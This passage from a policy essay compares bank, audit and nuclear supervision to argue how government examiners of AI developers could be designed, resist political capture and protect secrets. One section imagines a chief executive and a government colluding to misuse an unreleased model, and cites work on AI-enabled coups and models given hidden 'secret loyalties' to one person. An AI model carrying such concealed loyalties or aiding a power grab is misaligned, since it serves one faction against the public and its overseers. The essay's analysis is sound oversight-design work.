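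The nuclear case has a more direct connection with AI. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. The companies want five to fifty gigawatts of additional power by 2028, and a large conventional reactor supplies about one. Guerra and Khlaaf also object that the executive order of May 2025 reduced the NRC's independence. AI companies were not alone in wanting faster nuclear licensing, and the order does not prove that they caused the inspection cuts. But it suggests how much weight their interests might carry with an AI regulator.

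Earlier governments weakened supervision too. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) reports that the savings-and-loan office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 after a campaign by politicians and businesses that had begun in the 1950s. Of its 48 supervisory employees, 37 left, and the two remaining field agents had almost 500 institutions to watch. Tarullo notes that the weak supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and the other banks that failed in 2023 had continued under both Republican and Democratic appointees, so a change of government is not the only danger.

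Duties that Congress had written into law held up best. Bank supervisors must still carry out a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and the PCAOB must still inspect the largest audit firms every year. The House voted to abolish the PCAOB, which only an act of Congress could do, but the provision was dropped after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it broke the rules for budget bills. But no statute fixed the number of nuclear inspection hours or defined a "matter requiring attention", so the agencies could change both on their own.

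However, the surviving duties mostly specify how often an authority must inspect rather than how thoroughly. The NRC plans to meet the legal requirement for mock attacks by watching an exercise that the plant's owner runs. An AI statute should therefore be more specific, for example by requiring the authority to compare privileged accounts with the logs and review senior executives' exceptions every year. A later government could still understaff the authority, but it could not reduce these checks to reading the company's summary.

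Publication did not prevent the cuts, but it helped outsiders see them. King's published figures show how many inspection hours the NRC cut, and Kramer could question the fall in audit deficiencies because the PCAOB publishes results for each firm. Outsiders cannot do the same for a particular bank. But officials can change what they publish, as the NRC did when it decided to stop telling Congress how many plants fail their exercises, so the law would have to list the figures that the authority must report.

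Having more than one authority gave some protection, because the Federal Reserve did not join the other two bank regulators' rule of August 2026. But it had already told its examiners to focus on material financial risks, and the president nominates the leaders of all three agencies, so their policies tend to shift in the same direction. Fixed terms don't guarantee much independence either. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

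A state or foreign government is more independent of Washington but may not be stricter. Amit Seru, one of the researchers who compared federal and state bank examiners, told a Hoover Institution seminar that where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of their government rescue money. A second authority helps most if both authorities can examine the developer. If the developer can choose between them, it will be tempted to choose the more lenient one, as Countrywide did.

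Commissioned audits have an advantage here, because an election does not change the contract between a company and its auditor, and customers will keep asking for SOC 2 reports whoever is president. But these audits never covered the executives. If a government weakened its public examiners, an audit required by law, such as the one in Illinois, could still keep some outsiders inside the company.

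### Examiners as a means of pressure

An authority can also use its powers too freely. American bankers and their customers have argued about this for years under the name "debanking", which means closing or refusing someone's account for reasons unrelated to their finances. In 2016 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency's officials had pressed several banks to stop offering advances on customers' tax refunds, a legal type of loan. In 2022 and 2023, the FDIC sent about two dozen letters asking banks to pause or delay services involving cryptocurrency. The letters became public only after Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, backed a lawsuit to obtain them.

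When a bank closes a customer's account, outsiders often can't tell whether an examiner pressed for it or the bank was being cautious. Banks have their own reasons to avoid businesses that might be laundering money, and they are not allowed to publish what examiners tell them. An executive order in August 2025 required regulators to stop considering a bank's reputation when they assess its risks, and to find and penalise banks that had turned customers away for political or religious reasons. Examiners who once pressed banks to drop certain customers may now press them to keep others, although the order's supporters saw it as an end to political pressure.

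"Unsafe or unsound" is a loose standard. Tarullo points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. An AI supervisor would have even more latitude, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Wills accepts that supervisors might act arbitrarily, discourage useful inventions or leave companies unsure how to comply, but thinks careful design and hiring can contain these risks.

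The usual safeguard is an appeal. Since 1994 each federal bank regulator has had to let banks appeal examiners' decisions within the agency, to someone who does not report to the official who made the decision. Few banks do, partly because they will meet the same examiners again next year. Audit firms can take a finding to the SEC, which is better because it is a separate agency. An AI developer should be able to get a quick court hearing if the supervisor orders it to stop using a model. It should also be able to publish any demand from the supervisor that it considers political, with the security details removed.

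Governments can already pressure AI developers without examiners. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, as Lawfare recounts. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. A supervisor working under a statute, with written findings and a right of appeal, would arguably leave less room for such pressure. But it would also give a government that wanted control a permanent team inside each company.

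#### If the government and the chief executive are on the same side

Suppose the secret user of the exempt account is a senior government official. The chief executive has lent him an unreleased model so he can look for compromising material on members of the opposition, and hopes for a large contract in return. The examiners find the missing logs and report them. The head of their authority then gets a call from the president's office and closes the case.

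Every safeguard against a dishonest chief executive has relied on an authority that wants to stop him, but in this case the authority doesn't. Reporting to independent directors might still help, though they may have few others to turn to if they can't trust the regulator.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), warn that the leaders of a government or an AI company could use advanced AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they would normally need to seize power. They want developers and governments to agree on rules against such use, to train models to refuse to take part, and to have outsiders test for "secret loyalties", or hidden instructions to serve a particular person. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems. A supervisor that answers to one president does not meet that last condition if it is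 the only outsider able to see inside the company.

Since 1998, American tax law has made it a crime for the president, the vice-president, their staff or most cabinet members to ask the tax authority to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. Under a similar rule for AI examiners, the president would commit a crime by asking them to start or stop an examination of a particular developer, and any official who received such a request would have to report it.

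Inspectors general are a weaker safeguard than they look, though. The president appoints the one who reviews the OCC, subject to Senate confirmation, and that inspector general keeps both the Treasury Secretary and Congress informed, according to Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. So a finding about a senior executive should also go automatically to someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a state authority or a congressional committee where both parties can read it. The alert that an account has stopped logging could go to two authorities at the same time.

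Employees who report risks need to be able to bypass the government as well. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, recommends secure channels for staff to disclose risks, and protection for those who use them. These channels won't help in this case if they lead only to the authority that closed the investigation.

The law should also limit what examiners and the authority can do. Examiners need to read records, and the authority may need to order a company to stop using a model for a few days while a judge considers the matter. The law should bar both from using the model for the government's own purposes, choosing the company's managers or taking a copy of the weights, none of which their work requires. A government determined to seize a developer could ignore these limits, but its officials would be breaking a clear law in front of engineers,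 directors and perhaps foreign regulators.

An audit commissioned by the company at least keeps the government out of the process, and a non-profit evaluator that takes no money from either the company or the government may be the best witness to a deal between them. But the evaluator can stay only as long as the company allows. A chief executive with the government's support could end the arrangement, and nobody in authority would object.

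### The secrets that examiners carry away

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft noticed an account with administrator rights behaving oddly in the OCC's email system. Someone was using it to read the staff's mail. OCC examiners look for unwatched administrator accounts like this one at banks. The agency shut the account down and called in outside investigators, according to its letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025). Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the intruders are believed to have had access since June 2023, about 20 months, and to have reached more than 150,000 emails from over 100 accounts.

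The emails contained confidential information about banks' financial condition. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks also regularly give the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses, which a hacker could use to plan an attack. Two months after the discovery, the OCC was still working out what the intruders had taken. CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident* reports that the acting Comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

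JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citigroup, which was under an OCC order, kept sending it. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that he sympathised with the banks but called their decision a fundamental breakdown of the agency's authority to examine. An AI developer could use a similar breach as a reason, or an excuse, to refuse access just when examiners had started asking about an executive.

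Examiners inside the banks kept their access throughout, which is a good argument for examining AI developers in the same way. The examiner would read logs and settings on a machine at the developer's premises that could display the records but not send them anywhere. The authority's own files would contain the finding, such as the dates on which an account had no logs, and a reference to the evidence. A thief who broke into the authority would learn about a gap that the company had probably closed by then. The authority would never have a copy of the model, so nobody could steal it from there, and a government could not quietly take it from its own examiners.

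The drawback is that examiners work more slowly and depend on the company to preserve what they saw. A ban on notes, which Illinois allows developers to impose on auditors, would make this worse. It would be better to let examiners store notes and copies of logs on an encrypted machine at the site, with only the authority holding the key. They could also take away a digital fingerprint of each log file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but reveals nothing about its contents. On a later visit, they could use it to check whether the file had been altered.

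The authority also needs security at least as good as it demands from developers, and someone else should test that security. Examiners will still have to share some secrets, because they must be able to send serious findings to a second authority or a court. Otherwise, the rules that keep secrets from thieves would also shield the chief executive from scrutiny.

Commissioned auditors are not obviously better at protecting secrets. In 2017 Deloitte admitted that hackers had broken into its email system, reportedly through an administrator account protected only by a password. A narrow audit exposes fewer secrets, because the auditor never asks for most of them. But developers already give outside evaluators access to unreleased models and training records, and those evaluators are often small organisations with far less money for security than a government. They need the same locked-down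 machines if they are to keep this access.
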